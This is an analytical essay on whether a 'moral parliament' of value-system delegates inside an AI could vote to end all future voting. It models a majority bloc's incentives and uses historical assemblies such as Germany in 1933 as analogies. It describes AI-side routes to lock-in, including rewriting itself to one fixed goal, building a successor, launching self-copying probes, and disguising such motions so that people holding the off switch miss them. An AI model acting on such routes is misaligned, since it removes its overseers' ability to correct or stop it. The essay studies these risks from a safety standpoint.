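# Can a parliament inside an AI vote to end all future voting?

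## What would it mean for an AI's parliament to vote itself out of existence?

A moral parliament is a method for deciding what to do when unsure which moral theory is right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched the idea, which he was developing with Toby Ord, in a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Each theory that a person finds plausible sends delegates to an imaginary assembly, in proportion to how probable the person thinks the theory is. The delegates trade support on one issue for support on another and then vote, and the person does what the assembly decides.

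In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in the view that only human welfare counts, 30% in a view that also counts vertebrates, 10% in a view that counts all animals down to clams, and 20% in a rule against eating pork. In a parliament of 100, these views get 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates. Pork pie suits the largest group, but the other 60 delegates oppose it. Linguine with clams suits 50, but the ten who represent the all-animals view strongly object. Few delegates would pick lentil curry first, but none strongly object to it, and Newberry and Ord think the delegates would most plausibly settle on it after bargaining.

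The simpler methods do worse. If Kira followed her favourite theory, she would order the pork pie, even though she thinks that theory is 60% likely to be wrong. She could instead weigh each theory's verdict by how much is at stake according to that theory, but then a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a human could dominate all her choices, however unlikely she thought it was. In the parliament, a theory's power depends only on its number of seats, which doesn't increase with the stakes it assigns.

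### Delegates for people instead of theories

The delegates could speak for people, companies or states that share one powerful AI, rather than for theories. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applies Bostrom's model to people in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on Arbital. The page is about his proposal that a very advanced AI should do what existing people would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, so far as their wishes then agree. He uses the model to show how a minority that cares intensely about one decision, such as people who want animals protected, could use its limited influence on that decision.

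This is an argument by analogy, and Thomas Cederborg points out a flaw in it in a 2025 post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. A person rarely gives credence to a moral theory that favors hurting another theory, but among billions of people, some certainly want to hurt others. This causes trouble in Bostrom's version because the delegates act as if a lottery weighted by votes decided the outcome (a rule called proportional chances voting), although the option with the most votes wins. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky supposes that 1% of people would like to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. A 1% chance of it cancels the whole value of the good future, so the other 99% will concede nearly anything to avert it. Yudkowsky now considers this reason enough to drop the lottery, but Cederborg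 notes that without it, any cohesive bloc with a bare majority can do whatever it likes to the rest.

An internal parliament is a decision procedure inside an AI in which delegates for different value systems bargain and vote on what the AI does. AI Safety Book's *Moral Uncertainty*, a teaching text, suggests that AI systems could simulate a parliament of moral views or of stakeholders. Researchers have built partial versions. In *Automated Parliaments*, Forster, Ouwerx and Ragoler (2023) designed delegates that each combine three language models. One writes a response that fits the delegate's outlook, one edits the other delegates' responses, and one helps to score the results. They tested the scoring stage on morally contentious scenarios, where its error measure was 57.3% lower than that of a single plain prompt. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses a jury of small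 reward models, each fitted to predict how one person would rank an AI's possible answers. The models rank the answers, and a voting rule picks the one the AI gives.

### Why keep voting?

One alternative is to merge everyone's aims into a single goal at the start and never consult them again. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi supports this. If the parties agree on how likely the various outcomes are, any policy that can't be improved for one party without making another worse off maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Rivals who merged their AI projects could therefore set the weights once, in the merger agreement.

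Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that this fails when the parties hold different beliefs. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. A robot that weights the two equally always splits the cake, since a split scores 20 and giving either of them the whole cake scores 15. Both would prefer a robot that gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour, because each is 90% confident of winning and so expects 27. No fixed pair of weights produces that policy. Critch and Russell's agent instead shifts weight towards the party whose predictions come true, using a formula that follows from the initial agreement rather than a vote, and the parties' utility functions stay the same.

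Values change too, and here the case for continuing votes is stronger. Freedman imagines that the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which founded the field, had succeeded in building AI, aligned it to the values of its time and put it to work as widely as language models are used today. Its values would now look repressive, and its continued use would hold everyone else to them. Her jury avoids this because new jurors are easy to add. The system keeps its resource-intensive components and fits only a short list of weights for each new person. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), an openly speculative essay, makes the argument in terms of probability. It compares an AI with one final goal to a reasoner who starts out certain and so can't be moved by any evidence. It proposes instead aligning the AI to a constitution that keeps many value systems in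 play and open to revision, and that makes it extremely hard to take any action that removes the mechanisms of government.

Continuing to vote can also do harm. With three equal blocs, two-thirds of the delegates may prefer *x* to *y*, two-thirds *y* to *z*, and two-thirds *z* to *x*. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect, because a series of separate votes can leave every bloc worse off than a different series would have. The harm disappears only if the parliament settles everything in a single decision. A delegate may therefore want to stop voting in good faith.

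### What the founding texts leave open

A parliament that keeps meeting needs rules about itself, and the founding texts contain few. Bostrom conceded in a comment, reproduced in the LessWrong thread *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, that he and Ord had not defined how the agenda is set. Newberry and Ord ask how motions come before the parliament, how it gets its voting method and how long delegates serve, but they set most of these questions aside. They tentatively suggest proportional chances voting as the method and common sense for choosing motions. They leave the question of when a parliament may repeal its earlier policies to future work. None of this settles whether the parliament may vote on itself.

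The omission is harmless for Kira. Newberry and Ord treat her parliament as already in session whenever she faces a hard decision, and its seats come from her credences, which the imaginary delegates can't change by voting. If the delegates dissolved the parliament, Kira would still be unsure about morality and could convene them again.

An AI that uses a parliament as an ongoing part of its decision-making is different because the delegates decide what the AI does, and a capable AI can rewrite its own code, build a successor, or delete the records it uses to allot seats. Freedman's jury is closer to Kira's parliament in this respect. The jurors rank answers, while a designer outside the system picks the jurors and the voting rule, so the jurors cannot dismiss the jury through their rankings. The problem arises when nobody outside the system controls those choices, or when the AI's own actions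 can change them.

Participants in two workshops in Boston encountered a version of this problem, which they called ensemble stability. One of them described it in the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* thread. In this version, an AI whose values come from a voting system is about to build a more powerful successor and considers giving it only some of the original value systems. Delegates whose systems would be included vote for the plan, and the rest vote against it. The participants looked for a voting system that would reliably reject such plans, but nothing they tried worked. They also considered a special rule for building successors, but thought it would be hard to define "successor" without loopholes. A forum comment is weak evidence that no solution exists, but it shows that people who tried to make the model precise encountered this problem early.

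### Five forms of abolition motion

A parliament of 100 delegates might have three blocs, each made up of the delegates of one value system or of several that vote together. Bloc A has 55 seats, B has 30 and C has 15. A simple majority decides everything, including the rules, and the delegates know this, so there is no pretended lottery as in Bostrom's proposal. Any motion passes with 51 votes, so A can pass one alone, while B and C together would need six delegates from A. Seats depend on the AI's credences or on the strength of the parties it serves, so the size of each bloc may change in the next session. If seats reflect credences, A's 55 means that the AI thinks value system A is only slightly more likely than not to be correct, which is a weak basis for a permanent decision.

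An abolition motion is one that, if passed, ends later votes or leaves them without effect, whether or not it says so. It can take five forms:

1. Open dissolution: bloc A moves that the parliament close at the end of the session and never sit again.
2. Permanent transfer of power: bloc A moves that a program of its own design take all future decisions, with no provision for recalling it.
3. Adoption of one fixed goal: bloc A moves that the AI rewrite itself to maximise A's values and consult nobody afterwards.
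4. Removal of rival delegates: bloc A moves that B and C lose their 45 seats, after which the parliament goes on meeting and A's delegates vote among themselves.
5. An irreversible act that leaves later votes nothing to decide: bloc A moves that the AI send out self-copying probes, built to A's values and beyond recall, to claim every resource within reach.

Some decisions that could end a parliament's power already appear in the literature, and not always as dangers. In an earlier post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg analyses a version of Yudkowsky's proposal in which the delegates vote exactly once, on which successor AI to build. He chose a single vote because a series of votes can cycle through the same options. That vote permanently transfers the parliament's power, unless the winning design contains another parliament. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023)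 studies how artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task a person can) might fix the course of the long-term future. One of its examples of an irreversible event is independent groups sending out colonisation waves in different directions, after which global coordination is permanently impossible, even if no bloc intended that result.

Dissolution, transfer of power and the removal of delegates are rule-changing motions, since they concern how the parliament is composed or decides. A motion to adopt a fixed goal or launch probes can be proposed as an ordinary decision about what the AI should do next, and a safeguard that checks only rule changes would let it through. Motions also differ in how far they go. Lending power to a program for a year, with a right of recall, abolishes nothing, and neither does unseating a single delegate. But if A cuts the opposition from 45 seats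 to 20, the opposition needs 18 defectors from A to win a vote in the remaining chamber of 75, up from six before the cut. Later votes then matter much less, even though nobody has ended them.

### Why later votes cannot repair it

After most bad decisions, a parliament can still vote to change course. Suppose bloc A commits the AI's entire budget to a project that turns out badly. New evidence then lowers A's seats from 55 to 45, and at the next session B and C, with 55 seats between them, cancel the project. The money is gone, but nothing more is lost. If A had passed an abolition motion in the first session, the same evidence would have changed nothing, because there would have been no later session in which to use the new seats. People who value democracy because it can correct its own mistakes therefore have a particular reason to fear abolition.

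Abolition differs from other irreversible decisions because it leaves the parliament unable to correct any later mistakes, or abolition itself if that was a mistake. A parliament that lets a species die out can't undo that with a later vote, but it can still vote on everything else.

In mathematics, an absorbing state is one that a process can enter but never leave. The end of voting is an absorbing state only if nothing can restore voting. In human politics, voting has often been restored. *AGI and Lock-in* lists foreign invasion, the deaths of leaders, internal rebellion and the social effects of new technology among the things that have brought regimes down, and notes that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. It then argues that advanced AI could weaken all of these threats. AI systems do not age, copies in many places survive local disasters, error-correcting codes keep stored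 values from decaying, and a regime whose soldiers and officials are loyal machines has no human supporters to turn against it. The argument is about what is feasible, and it assumes that engineers can make AI hold the values they intend and that the regime has no rival of comparable strength. If people outside the AI keep a working off switch or a backup of the old parliament, a vote to end voting may be as temporary as many human ones have been. Without such help, the AI's parliament risks more in a single vote than a national assembly does, because there may be no other way to restore voting.

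*AGI and Lock-in* also defines this kind of permanence, which it calls lock-in. An important feature of the future is locked in at some moment if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, had defined lock-in by whether key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. The definitions can differ when people are able to reverse a change but unlikely to do so. After B and C lose their seats, for example, the 55 remaining delegates could restore them but almost certainly won't. The range of likely outcomes has clearly narrowed, as the newer definition requires, but applying Ord's definition requires first deciding whose ability to make the change counts. The newer definition also has a weakness, acknowledged in the paper,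 because it does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and would still listen to an argument.

Constitutional lawyers have terms for three ways to stop an assembly from voting away its own power. An entrenchment clause makes another rule harder to change than ordinary law. If dissolution required two-thirds of the 100 delegates, for instance, bloc A would be 12 votes short. An eternity clause forbids certain constitutional changes by any majority, so even a vote of 100 to 0 would not count. Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict those who would use its freedoms to abolish it. In the example, this might mean barring bloc A from the chamber before it could bring its motion. All three come from states, where courts, armies and voters outside the assembly can make it follow its rules. Applying them to an AI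 is an argument by analogy, and an internal parliament may have nobody outside it to enforce its rules.

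## Why would a majority end voting while it is ahead?

Bloc A has 55 of the 100 seats today, but it may not keep them for long. Suppose that B and C always vote together against A, and that the majority has a 10% chance of changing hands after each session. Suppose also that each session of delay reduces the value of a gain to A to 95% of what it was, which economists call a discount factor of 0.95. These numbers and the payoffs that follow are only illustrative.

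### What abolition is worth

Say that the side with the majority gets 1 from each session and the other side gets 0. If A abolishes voting and rules alone, it gets 1 in every session for ever, which is worth

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20.

If voting continues, A will sometimes be ahead and sometimes behind. Each position is worth what A gets in the current session plus 95% of what it can expect afterwards:

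Ahead = 1 + 0.95 × (0.9 × Ahead + 0.1 × Behind)

Behind = 0 + 0.95 × (0.1 × Ahead + 0.9 × Behind)

Adding the equations gives Ahead + Behind = 20. Subtracting the second from the first gives Ahead − Behind = 1 / (1 − 0.76), or about 4.2. Being ahead is therefore worth about 12.1, and being behind about 7.9. A gives up almost 8 points by letting the next vote happen.

A different chance of losing the majority would change the 12.1 but not the conclusion, because abolition gives A 1 per session, the most it can ever get. A gains more from abolition if it puts more weight on future sessions. With a discount factor of 0.99, abolition is worth 100 and continued voting about 52, because A expects to be ahead only half the time in the long run if voting continues.

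The blocs could compromise by splitting the AI's resources equally in every session. Suppose that half of the resources are worth 0.8 to a bloc, because it spends the first half on what it values most. Each bloc then gets 0.8 / 0.05 = 16. A prefers this to taking turns, but it still prefers abolishing voting.

Economists have studied when a ruling party will share in this way. In *A Theory of Political Compromise*, Dixit, Grossman and Gul model two parties that divide a fixed pie in each period, while power shifts between them at random. The party in power decides the division, but it may leave something for its rival because it hopes for the same treatment later. In the published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), the ruling party's share depends on how strong it is now and on whether it has been even stronger since it last took office. In *On Dynamic Compromise*, Bowen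 and Zahran study a legislature where the last division stands until a simple majority replaces it. They find that compromise can last if the first division is not too unequal. Both models run for an infinite number of periods, and although a majority can be greedy, it can't end the game.

A will choose to keep voting only if voting produces something that A can't get by ruling alone. Suppose that compromise and learning raise the payoffs to 1.5 for the side that is ahead and 1.2 for the side that is behind. Then Ahead + Behind = 2.7 / 0.05 = 54, and Ahead − Behind = 0.3 / 0.24 = 1.25, so being ahead is worth about 27.6 and A would rather keep voting.

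These payoffs are generous, because they mean that A does better in opposition than as permanent ruler. Compromise alone could never make that happen, since a ruling bloc can already do whatever it likes with the AI's resources. The extra value has to come from learning, for example when rival delegates find mistakes in A's plans, or from outsiders who cooperate with the AI only while it still consults everyone. A permanent ruler could do some of this learning by itself, and the more it could do, the weaker the case for voting.

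The payoffs needn't be quite so high. In this model, A keeps voting if 60% of its payoff when ahead plus 40% of its payoff when behind is more than 1. If its payoff when ahead is 1.2, its payoff when behind must be more than 0.7. That is hard to achieve when the blocs want very different things, because a policy that suits one is worth little to the other. Something similar happens among human voters. *Polarization versus Democracy* presents evidence that people in polarised electorates will give up democratic principles for their party's interests.

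Even when a good compromise exists, the delegates may not find it. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), an AI agent acted on the votes of two moral theories. A trolley was heading for a crowd, and the agent could do nothing, push a large man into its path, or switch it to a track with two people on it. Utilitarianism favoured pushing the man and deontology favoured doing nothing, so switching tracks was the compromise. The agent had trouble compromising under Nash voting, which lets the theories vote tactically. Variance voting, which doesn't, produced the compromise easily when the agent had similar credence in the two theories. The delegates in an internal parliament bargain and vote tactically, so a payoff of 1.2 in opposition is not guaranteed.

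### Striking first

So far, A has assumed that B and C will go on voting when their turn comes. Suppose instead that A expects them to abolish voting as soon as they take the lead, and to leave A with nothing. A now gets 1.5 in each session until it first loses its majority, and 0 from then on:

Ahead = 1.5 + 0.95 × 0.9 × Ahead = 1.5 / (1 − 0.855) ≈ 10.3.

Abolition is still worth 20, so A abolishes voting first, even though it would have preferred a parliament that lasted.

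| If voting continues | A's payoff when ahead | A's payoff when behind | Value of continuing | Value of abolishing now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1 | 0 | 12.1 | 20 |
| Equal split every session | 0.8 | 0.8 | 16 | 20 |
| Compromise and learning | 1.5 | 1.2 | 27.6 | 20 |
| The same, but rivals abolish voting once ahead | 1.5 | 0 for good | 10.3 | 20 |

A doesn't need to be certain of its rivals' plans. If it thinks there is a 44% chance that they would abolish voting, continuing is worth about 0.44 × 10.3 + 0.56 × 27.6, which is almost exactly 20. With any higher chance, A does better by abolishing voting first. Its rivals can make the same calculation about A, so two blocs that both want the parliament to continue can still end it because each suspects the other will.

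Alia Braley and colleagues (2023), in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, call this a subversion dilemma and look for it among American voters. They compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, no matter what the other does. The model above is more hopeful, because a bloc that trusts its rivals does better by not betraying them. Their findings fit this model. Democrats and Republicans both greatly overestimated the other side's willingness to undermine democracy, and those who overestimated it most were the most willing to undermine it themselves. The researchers then asked people seven questions about the other side and told them the true answer after each one. People who got the answers became less willing to undermine democracy and less likely to vote for candidates who would. In a later contest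 with 32,059 participants, this treatment reduced anti-democratic attitudes more than any of the other 24 finalists.

Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke (2025), in *Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"*, repeated the study in Germany, which has many parties. The reassurance lowered average willingness to subvert democratic norms from 0.25 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, a slightly larger effect than in the original study. But the effect seems fragile. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found that the corrections had no effect when people also received competing information. All these experiments measured what people said in a survey, which may differ from what they would do in a crisis.

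The size of the misperception matters too. *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, a study of the American public, found that people overestimated the other party's support for breaking democratic norms, sometimes by a factor of four to five. In the model, a bloc would end voting for no good reason if it thought its rivals had a 60% chance of turning on it when the real chance was 15%.

We don't know whether AI delegates would make such mistakes. If they could read one another's code or reasoning, they might correct mistaken fears more reliably than human voters can, but they might also find that their fears were justified.

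### Why human majorities hold another election

Many human majorities that could profit from ending elections still hold them, but others do not. In his slides *Democracy*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski (2024) counts 555 elections that changed who held power since the Second World War, compared with 320 coups.

Przeworski's earlier essay *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999) explains why anyone obeys an election result. He imagines that a coin toss chooses the government. The winner gets more than half of the benefits and is supposed to toss the coin again when its term ends. The loser would gain something by rebelling now, but it does better to wait if it has a good enough chance of winning a later toss. Cancelling the next toss would benefit the winner, but the loser would then have no reason to wait and might fight. The winner therefore tosses again if it would lose more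 in a fight than by spending a term in opposition, even if neither side values democracy for its own sake.

Real countries vote instead of tossing coins, and Przeworski thinks a vote also warns each side roughly how many people would fight for the other. This is why Friedrich Engels called ballots "paper stones". The warning becomes less reliable once wars depend more on professional soldiers and technology than on how many people fight.

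In *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006), James Fearon turned an earlier version of this argument into a formula. Let *p* be a party's chance of winning any given election, *q* its chance of winning a fight for permanent power, and *α* the share of the contested resources that a fight would destroy. Both parties prefer elections if *p* lies between (1 − *α*)*q* and (1 − *α*)*q* + *α*. Suppose a fight would destroy a fifth of the resources and the rich would have a 90% chance of winning it. The rich then accept elections only if their chance of winning each one is at least 72%, and the poor would rather fight if that chance is above 92%.

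Bloc A has a far stronger temptation to end voting. If the AI carries out any motion that passes, A wins the "fight" with certainty and destroys nothing, so *q* is 1 and *α* is 0. Both limits then equal 1, and A accepts further votes only if it is certain to win all of them. For A to accept them without that certainty in the winner-takes-all version of the small model, an attempt to end voting would need about a 40% chance of failing and leaving A with nothing.

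If states or companies merged their AI projects but kept their own power stations and computers, those who lost the vote might be able to threaten to cut off the AI. This would work like the threat of rebellion in a country, although this is an argument by analogy. If the AI depends on nobody, its minority delegates have no similar threat. They can't strike or protest, and the motion has just removed their votes.

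A minority with some outside power must still coordinate. Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, as Fearon describes it, a ruler can violate the rights of one of two groups, and only a joint challenge can reverse the violation. The group left alone has a reason to stay out, because it would lose something by challenging the ruler. It joins in only if it expects that otherwise nobody will help when its own rights are violated. If A removed B's delegates and left C's in place, C would face this choice, and might even receive a share of what B lost.

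Fearon goes further and asks why a country needs elections at all. If the threat of revolt can force a ruler to hold elections, it could also force the ruler to share resources directly. He answers with a series of models in which a ruler distributes resources each period. The citizens can depose the ruler if enough of them protest, though protesting lowers a citizen's payoff. When everyone can see what everyone else received, the citizens can agree to protest whenever anyone gets less than the agreed share. With a discount factor of 0.95, this can get them up to 95% of the resources. But in another stable outcome, nobody protests because nobody expects anyone else to, and the ruler keeps everything.

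The agreement is harder to keep when people see only their own share. Someone who gets too little can't tell whether others did too, and a protest by a handful of people may go unnoticed. Fearon proves that if small protests are invisible, then in every stable outcome without protests the ruler gives the citizens nothing. Elections solve the problem because everyone can see when a ruler cancels one or refuses to leave after losing, so all the citizens know at the same time that they should act.

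Delegates in one chamber have an advantage over a scattered population because they can watch every vote. However, a cancelled election works as a signal only because it is unmistakable. Openly dissolving the parliament would be just as clear, but the people with access to the off switch might mistake a motion to launch self-copying probes for ordinary business until the probes had left.

Przeworski's evidence on when democracies survive also fits the idea that parties accept defeat when they expect another turn in office. Democracies are more likely to fall when one party holds more than two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. They are most stable when the head of government changes more than once every five years but less than once every two. Income matters much more than either of these factors. An average democracy with an income per head below $1,000 had an expected life of about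 eight years, and at the time of the essay none had fallen in a country richer than Argentina in 1976, at $6,055 per head. One possible reason is that rich countries have more to lose in a fight. However, these are correlations, and they come from countries where people can fight back.

### Settling everything at once

A bloc can also want to end voting in order to benefit everyone. Suppose A leads this session and the parliament must decide whether to build on a wetland. Building is worth 1 to A, while saving the wetland is worth 10 to B and C. In the next session B and C lead, and A has 10 at stake in the decision while they have 1. If each majority gets its way, each side wins 1 and loses 10. Both would gain by swapping the two decisions.

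Such a swap is hard to arrange in a parliament that decides one thing at a time. A could give way on the wetland in return for a promise, but the next majority could break the promise, and the seats may have changed by then. Newberry and Ord trace the difficulty to how the parliament allots power. Seats don't reflect stakes, so a separate vote can't take into account that one theory has little at stake now and much at stake later. The delegates can make these trades only if they consider the decisions together, and the more decisions they bundle, the more trades they can make. At the limit, the parliament would convene once and choose a plan for every situation that will ever arise.

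That plan is an abolition motion, and it might pass with all 100 votes. No bloc expects to lose by it, since each can insist on terms at least as good as it expects from future sessions. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) derives a step-by-step rule for such an agreement between two parties, and Critch and Russell's cake-dividing robot follows a rule of this kind. After the agreement, the AI needs no further votes.

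Newberry and Ord nonetheless reject the single decision as a practical method. It avoids the arbitrary choice of when to convene the parliament, but it requires thinking through all of one's future decisions at once, which they judge "intractably complex". This leaves them with a dilemma, because narrow decisions miss trades.

A more capable AI might cope with the complexity, but moral learning is a greater difficulty. The plan reflects the AI's credences on the day of the vote, and the AI may later conclude that value system A deserves 20 seats instead of 55. The delegates could try to allow for this by writing branches into the plan, such as one for if the AI's credence in A falls to 20% and another for if it rises to 70%. They would weigh each branch by its probability when they bargained. But they can write branches only for changes they can describe in advance. If someone later thinks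 of a moral theory that nobody had considered, the plan has no branch for it and the theory has no delegates.

Przeworski gives a similar reason why human rivals don't sign a permanent agreement to divide power. No contract can cover every situation, and whoever decides the cases it leaves out can use that power to weaken the others until the contract is worthless. An AI that carries out the plan faithfully might not abuse that power as a dictator would, but it would still have to decide those cases without asking the delegates.

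Philosophers have written little about how a moral parliament should handle deals over time. In richard_ngo's (2019) forum thread *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, Wei Dai called a closely related question a central open problem for the model and was surprised that several theses and papers on moral uncertainty didn't address it.

Both sides can gain from trade without closing the parliament. If the parliament could make binding promises about particular later decisions, A could trade the wetland for the question it cares about, and both sides could keep their seats. Such promises would restrict later votes, and enough of them would leave little to vote on. A bloc that proposes in good faith the plan covering every later decision may see it as only the last step in that process.

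### Small risks over many sessions

A parliament that expects to sit for a very long time needs every majority to resist these motives. If the majority has a 10% chance of changing hands each session, it will change about ten times in 100 sessions, and only one majority has to pass a motion to end voting. In 1933, for instance, the German Reichstag held a single vote to pass the Enabling Act, which gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without the Reichstag.

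Suppose each session has only a 1% chance of passing a motion to abolish voting. The chance that voting survives 100 sessions is then 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the chance that it survives 500 is less than 1%. An AI that held a session every minute would reach 500 sessions in a little over eight hours.

Even a small constant risk therefore leads to abolition eventually if there is no limit on the number of sessions. The parliament has a real chance of lasting for ever only if the risk shrinks fast enough that its sum over all sessions is finite. If the risk starts at 1% and halves after every session, the sum is 2%, and the parliament has about a 98% chance of lasting for ever. If the risk is instead 1% in the first session, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and the parliament is certain to end eventually, though it still has about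 an 87% chance of surviving a million sessions.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays at 1% however many sessions a parliament has survived. If instead 1% of parliaments have a fatal flaw that shows up in the first session and the rest have none, any parliament that survives that session is safe. Risks that return with every new majority are closer to a constant 1%.

### What a lottery would change

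Newberry and Ord's preferred voting method changes who can exploit repeated votes. Under proportional chances voting, an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Even a small bloc can win, so everyone, including the majority, has a reason to bargain with it before the vote. Newberry and Ord value the method because it avoids what they call dictatorship by majority.

The same property makes the lottery dangerous when the motion is to abolish voting. If a bloc with five of the 100 delegates moves abolition in every session and everyone else votes against it, each motion has a 95% chance of failing. The chance that 60 in a row fail is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%, so the bloc has about a 95% chance of succeeding within 60 sessions. Bloc C, with 15 seats, would need only 19 sessions to reach the same probability. A bloc could also threaten such a motion to win concessions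 on everything else, much as the 1% who want to create a hell can in Yudkowsky's example.

A rule against repeating a motion would slow this down, if someone could decide which motions are the same. Newberry and Ord leave the choice of motions to common sense. That may be enough for choosing Kira's dinner, but it gives little protection against a delegate who rewords the motion each time.

Another of their reasons for avoiding a real lottery is that an option almost nobody supports will sometimes win. In their version, the lottery is only a pretence and the option with the most votes wins, so the five-delegate bloc never gets its way. Bloc A, with 55 delegates, succeeds at the first attempt. A higher threshold for motions to end voting would stop A, but only if A couldn't first vote to lower the threshold.

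This version also depends on the delegates' ignorance. Newberry and Ord admit that delegates in a real parliament would see through the deception over time, but they think one may stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. An AI may not be able to stipulate this if its parliament runs for many sessions and its delegates are capable and can see the results. If A voted as a bloc and won ten times in a row, the delegates could work out that a fair lottery would produce such a run only about once in 400 cases. A would then know that it no longer had to bargain.

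## How have real assemblies voted away their own power?

Bloc A would end voting to keep power for itself. Members of real assemblies have sometimes voted to give their power to others, which is harder to explain. This matters for any rule that requires more than a simple majority, because a bloc that falls short needs votes from delegates who will lose by the result. Five cases between 1660 and 1940 show how people won such votes. They apply to an AI's parliament only by analogy, since war, debt and fear played a large part in most of them.

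### Denmark, 1660–65

Before 1660, each new Danish king signed a coronation charter that limited his power and governed alongside the council of the realm, a small body of nobles. Wars with Sweden left the crown with debts it couldn't pay, and in 1660 Frederik III summoned the estates to Copenhagen to raise money. Nobles, clergy and burghers attended, but the peasants, who made up most of the population, had no seats. The clergy and burghers offered to make the crown hereditary. When the nobles did not agree, the king shut the city gates and put his troops on alert.

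After the nobles gave way, according to Aarhus University, the council of the realm was abolished, the charter was discarded and the three estates swore their oath to the king, all at a single meeting. Nobody had yet seen a new constitution. According to *Enevoldsarveregeringsakten og Kongeloven*, a Danish article on the documents that followed, the king promised to establish a form of government when he received the oaths, and historians have read this as a promise to replace the charters. In January 1661 the estates signed an act that gave him absolute and hereditary power.

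Frederik tried to make this permanent with the King's Law of 1665. According to Coxe's *Travels in Denmark*, the king could make, interpret or annul any law except this one, which had to remain irrevocable. *The Royal Statutes*, a museum text by Kongernes Samling, lists the king's only three duties: to worship God in the Lutheran way, keep the kingdom undivided and not diminish his own power. A later king who wanted to share power with the estates again would therefore have to break the law.

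Frederik VII gave up absolute power in March 1848, two months after coming to the throne, as revolutions spread across Europe and crowds marched in Copenhagen. The constitution of 1849 repealed the King's Law, except for its rules on the succession and a few other articles, according to a note to the translation *Lex Regia (Konge-Lov)*. The ban on changing the law had lasted 184 years, but only the king had the authority to enforce it, and he wanted the change.

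### Queensland, 1922

The governor of the Australian state of Queensland appointed members of its upper house, the Legislative Council, for life on the government's advice, and no law limited their number. The government needed a majority in both houses and the Crown's assent to abolish the council.

The Labor government asked the Council to consent to abolition twice, in 1915 and 1916. A history by the Queensland Parliament records that the Council refused by 26 votes to 3 and then by 19 to 3. The government could then put the question to the voters, and they rejected abolition in 1917 by about three to two.

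The remaining method was to pack the Council with new members. According to an account reprinted by Crikey, an Australian news site, the next Labor premier, Edward Theodore, did this with the help of the Speaker of the lower house, whom his government made lieutenant governor while the governor was away. The Speaker then appointed enough new councillors to give Labor a majority, on condition that they vote to abolish the Council. People called them the "Suicide Squad". Documenting Democracy's *Constitution Act Amendment Act 1922 (Qld)* dates the bill's passage through both houses to 3 November 1921. The Act took effect on 23 March 1922. The Queensland Parliament's *Constitution Act Amendment Act of 1922* (1922) opens with the standard formula that the Council had given its advice and consent.

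Labor's appointees outnumbered the old councillors, whom nobody had barred or threatened. Queensland has never restored its upper house. New South Wales later protected its own with a law requiring a referendum to abolish it. Queensland lost much less than Denmark, because elections to the lower house continued and voters could still dismiss a government. But the lower house could now pass laws without the approval of a second chamber.

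By analogy, a bloc that can create delegates can win almost any vote. Suppose bloc A holds 55 of the 100 seats in the AI's parliament. Dissolving the parliament requires two-thirds of the delegates, so bloc A is 12 votes short, but creating seats requires only a simple majority. Bloc A could vote itself 35 more seats and would then hold 90 of 135, exactly two-thirds. It might do the same less openly by altering the credences the AI uses to allocate seats.

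### Germany, 1933

Germany's constitution of 1919 was harder to change. At least two-thirds of the Reichstag's members had to be present, and two-thirds of those present had to vote for an amendment. The constitution set no explicit limit on what an amendment could change. The jurist Schneider explains in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (1953) that, according to the prevailing view at the time, the Reichstag could even use this procedure to decide whether Germany remained a democracy.

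The German parliament had lent the government power to make laws before. *Ermächtigungsgesetze von 1914 bis 1933 und die SPD* (2014), by the parliament's research service, lists eleven earlier enabling acts, most of them passed in wartime or an economic crisis. The Social Democrats had supported all ten passed between 1919 and 1927. By 1932 the Reichstag was making few laws anyway. Schneider counts five that year, compared with 60 emergency decrees by the president.

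The bill of March 1933 went much further. For four years, it would let Hitler's cabinet pass laws without the Reichstag, including laws that departed from the constitution. The cabinet would also take the Reichstag's powers over the budget, borrowing and treaties.

The election of 5 March had given the Nazis and their nationalist partners 340 of the 647 seats, a majority, but 92 short of two-thirds. The Social Democrats had 120 seats and the Communists 81. The Catholic Centre Party and several smaller parties held the other 106.

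The government allowed none of the Communists to take part, and many were already in prison or in hiding. Another 26 Social Democrats were missing because the police had arrested them or they had fled abroad, according to *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (Morsey 1992), a collection of documents about the act. The deputies who came had to pass a crowd of Nazi activists demanding full powers for Hitler. The Nazi leadership also sent SS troops into the building to intimidate them, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM).

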